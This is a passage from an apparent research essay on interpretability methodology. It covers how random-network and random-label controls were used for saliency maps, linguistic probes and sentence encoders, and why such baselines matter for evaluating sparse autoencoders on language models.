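Accuracy barely rises between 1,000 and 1,300 images, which suggests that the full network wasn't overfitting much. That supports half of the explanation. The experiment can't test the other half, which concerns Caltech-101, because that dataset has only 30 images per category and training failed altogether at 100 images and below.

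Random layers did badly on ImageNet, and this may have put later researchers off random baselines, though that is conjecture. Even if it did, the result shouldn't have reassured anyone about SAEs. The ImageNet experiment, by Yosinski and colleagues, compared random filters with filters trained on labels. Jarrett and colleagues had already found on NORB that filters trained on labels pull ahead of random ones when labels are plentiful. SAEs train without labels, like the sparse learners of 2009 to 2011, and the ImageNet experiment included no such learner.

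The ImageNet result is misleading about model size, because it suggests that the random baseline matters least in large models. In vision, random filters fell further behind trained ones as networks and datasets grew. But in the tests by Heap and colleagues, random transformers caught up with trained ones as the models grew from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The difference probably comes from the measure again. Sorting photographs into 1,000 categories requires information that random layers scramble, whereas a good fuzzing score requires little more than a word whose vector stays recognisable.

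### No labels to check against

Another explanation is that the goal changed. Vision researchers could compare learned and random features on the same labelled test, but an SAE produces a list of directions, and nobody has the correct list to check it against. Korznikov and colleagues call this the critical difficulty, and describe how researchers came to rely on four substitutes: reconstruction, readable latents, probing and editing.

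They add that dictionary learning theory already gave reason to doubt the first of these. Finding the best dictionary is computationally intractable in general, and without fairly strong conditions the data don't determine a single answer. For example, if two features always occur together in fixed proportions, a dictionary with one column for the pair reconstructs the data as well as one with a column for each, and more sparsely.

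The lack of ground truth is well documented. It explains why the measures were weak, but not why so few people tried them on something random. A random baseline needs a score but no ground truth, and if anything it is more useful when there is none. Researchers working on saliency maps also lacked ground truth, and they responded by randomising the network.

### Saliency maps that ignored the network

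A saliency map for a photograph of a bird usually shows something like the outline of a bird, which looks convincing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, checked whether the maps depend on what the classifier has learned. They used two tests:

- *Random weights.* They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the map at each step with the original.
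- *Random labels.* They trained a second classifier on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, which left it guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a properly trained classifier.

The simplest kind of map, the gradient, shows how much a small change in each pixel would change the score for a category. It and a method called GradCAM passed the tests. Two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same map even when every layer was random.

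A third group of methods was harder to judge. With integrated gradients, the bird was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks of the network. The maps from before and after randomisation remained strongly correlated when the researchers ignored the sign of each pixel's value, but when they kept the sign, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. SAE researchers later found that their results also depended on the measure. They could not tell trained transformers from random ones by fuzzing scores, but they could by the sparsity of the Jacobian.

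Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a standard tool that uses no training or classifier. Its output looked strikingly like some of the maps. They explained the resemblance using a network with one filter, a ReLU and a sum, close to the architecture that Saxe and colleagues had studied. For example, if a row of six pixels has the values 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, and each response is twice a pixel minus its right-hand neighbour, the responses are 1, 1, −1, 3 and 3. The ReLU turns the −1 into zero, and the network adds up the rest.

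Raising a pixel slightly changes its own response by twice as much, and lowers the response to its left by the same amount. Either effect counts only if ReLU let that response through. For the four inner pixels, the gradient is therefore 1, −1, 2 and 1. It equals 1 wherever the row is flat and differs only at the two pixels beside the edge. The weights 2 and −1 are arbitrary and the network has learned nothing, but its map still marks the edge. (Some filters would miss this particular edge, but real networks have many filters.)

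The random transformer that has a latent for "Tuesday" is a similar case. The output looks meaningful to a person because the edge is in the picture and the word is in the text. In both cases the meaning comes from the input and the architecture rather than from training.

### Probes that memorised the words

Language researchers ran into the problem when they used probes. By 2019, many papers had shown that a probe could read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model's activations. But a flexible enough probe can learn almost any labelling, whether or not the model represents it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this by training probes to predict labels that had been assigned to words at random.

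Their control task assigns every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. If "run" draws the tag for a comma, the right answer for "run" is the comma tag in every sentence. Only a probe that recognises words and memorises their random tags can do well. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe got 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes scored almost the same on real tags, but the second could have reached nearly all of its score by memorising.

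Hewitt and Liang also included a random-network baseline, which kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced the layers above them with untrained ones. The table gives linear-probe results in percent.

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

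On accuracy alone, a part-of-speech probe does only 0.3 points better on ELMo's second layer than on untrained layers. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the untrained layers keeping each word easy to identify, since knowing the word is usually enough to guess its part of speech. The second layer makes words harder to identify, but the probe does just as well on it, so the probe must be using something else the model has computed.

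Heap and colleagues reached much the same conclusion six years later, when they used token entropy to show how many of their random transformers' latents depend on single words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controlled baselines, but objects that the random control task doesn't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives each word a single fixed tag, so the best possible model is a lookup table.

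### Sentence encoders that needed no training

Wieting and Kiela asked how much training adds to sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a single vector. They combined pretrained word vectors in three ways and trained only a logistic regression classifier on the results. The simplest method multiplied each word's vector by the same random matrix, expanding it to 4,096 numbers, and then pooled the results over the sentence. The other two used recurrent networks with random weights, which read the words in order.

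They compared the random encoders with two well-known trained ones, InferSent and SkipThought, on ten tasks, including classifying film reviews by sentiment and questions by type. InferSent had learned from a large set of labelled sentence pairs, and SkipThought had taken about a month to train. On average, the best random encoder came within 1.7 points of InferSent and beat SkipThought by 0.4 points.

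That somewhat favors the random encoders, since their averages use the best of the three on each task. SkipThought also used older word vectors and might have done better with new ones. But most of the performance came from the word vectors, and earlier comparisons had partly hidden this by using vectors of different lengths. On question types, a plain average of 300-number word vectors scored 81.5%, the random projection to 4,096 numbers scored 88.8%, and InferSent, also with 4,096 numbers, scored 90.8%. A longer vector could therefore provide most of InferSent's apparent gain over the plain average, much as Coates and colleagues had gained accuracy on CIFAR-10 by adding features.

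Training helped with word order. Wieting and Kiela tested whether a classifier could detect two swapped neighbouring words from a sentence's vector, where chance is 50%. The random projection scored 49.8%, the best random network 62.9% and the trained SkipThought model 69.4%. But the random projection did better than SkipThought, 97.1% to 79.9%, when the task was to identify which of 1,000 words the sentence contained.

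So in all three language comparisons, random networks did well when a score depended on which words were present, and less well when it depended on context or word order. The high scores of random transformers, whose latents mostly track single words, therefore seem less surprising now than they did in January 2025.

### The early controls mostly passed

SAE researchers ran controls from the start. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on a shuffled one-layer transformer as a control. The same year, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* compared latents with random directions, and in 2024 Karvonen and colleagues included random networks in their board-game tests. All three teams reported that the learned features did better than the controls.

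Heap and colleagues accept the one-layer result and attribute its difference from their own to model size, since their smallest random models also scored relatively badly. On this account, the early teams ran the right test, but their models were too small for the random versions to score well. By 2024 researchers were training SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, models far larger than any in those controls. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao and colleagues, 2024), the GPT-4 paper, lists an experiment on "random data" among its authors' contributions. But random data are a different control from a random network, and probably an easier one to beat.

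The record shows that researchers ran the controls and counted them as successes. It is only a reasonable guess that this success is why others didn't repeat them on larger models.

The first control was also not a clear pass, because the shuffled model beat the trained one on activation predictions, the measure closest to the scores that became standard. This result, from a one-layer model, was available in 2023 as evidence against relying on the measure, and model size can't explain why later papers relied on it anyway.

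### What the papers cite

Neither Heap and colleagues nor Korznikov and colleagues cite any of the papers from 2009 to 2011 on random filters, K-means or random patches. Neither group cites Hewitt and Liang or Wieting and Kiela either.

Heap and colleagues cite older sources on the method itself, including Olshausen and Field's work from the 1990s, the 2006 paper on efficient sparse coding, and Andrew Ng's 2011 notes on sparse autoencoders. That year, Ng also co-wrote three papers reporting that random or simpler features could compete with learned ones. Heap and colleagues cite none of the papers that tested the method against a simpler alternative.

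Yann LeCun's work shows the same split. He co-wrote the Caltech-101 paper, and in 2021 he worked with Bruno Olshausen and two others on dictionary learning for transformers. Heap and colleagues cite the 2021 paper, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes its own approach as similar to that paper's. The 2023 paper also cites Olshausen and Field and the 2006 sparse coding paper.

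The random baseline reached SAE research less directly. The saliency paper by Adebayo and colleagues cites Saxe and colleagues as evidence that untrained networks already classify well. Heap and colleagues took their design from Adebayo and colleagues. Korznikov and colleagues use the saliency paper's term, "sanity checks", for their own tests, but they cite Heap and colleagues and not the saliency paper.

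It is uncertain why these papers were omitted. Authors leave out papers they know well, especially old ones from another field, and two reference lists don't show what everyone who trains SAEs has read. Heap and colleagues also asked the right question without the vision papers. It is plausible but unproven that the missing literature delayed the comparison.

### Was the lesson ever lost?

One could argue that researchers had not forgotten the earlier results. In 2019 Wieting and Kiela called it "well-known" that random weights do well, citing Jarrett and Saxe. Hewitt and Liang noted that earlier work on probes had already used models with random weights extensively.

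The habit is still alive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents control tasks as the baseline for a probe's accuracy. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) puts its own saliency maps through the weight test of Adebayo and colleagues, and finds that they change when the weights do. (The paper takes this as a sign that the maps show what the model sees. The test can't show that much, since a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong.)

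Controls of this kind also work on language models with billions of parameters. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which of a model's hidden states will lead to success when copied from a chain of reasoning into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state comes. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.263 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

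For the random-network baseline, it is fair to say that only a test of SAEs on large enough models was missing before 2025. People kept using the baseline on probes and saliency maps, and early SAE researchers used it too. The result changed when Heap and colleagues moved to bigger models.

Neither scale nor cost was much of an obstacle to testing the random-dictionary baseline. Korznikov and colleagues got their results on a model with 2 billion parameters, and each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one graphics card. Neither they nor O'Neill and colleagues tried a dictionary of randomly chosen activations, the closest equivalent of the random patches that did so well in 2011, which suggests that the earlier result had been forgotten.
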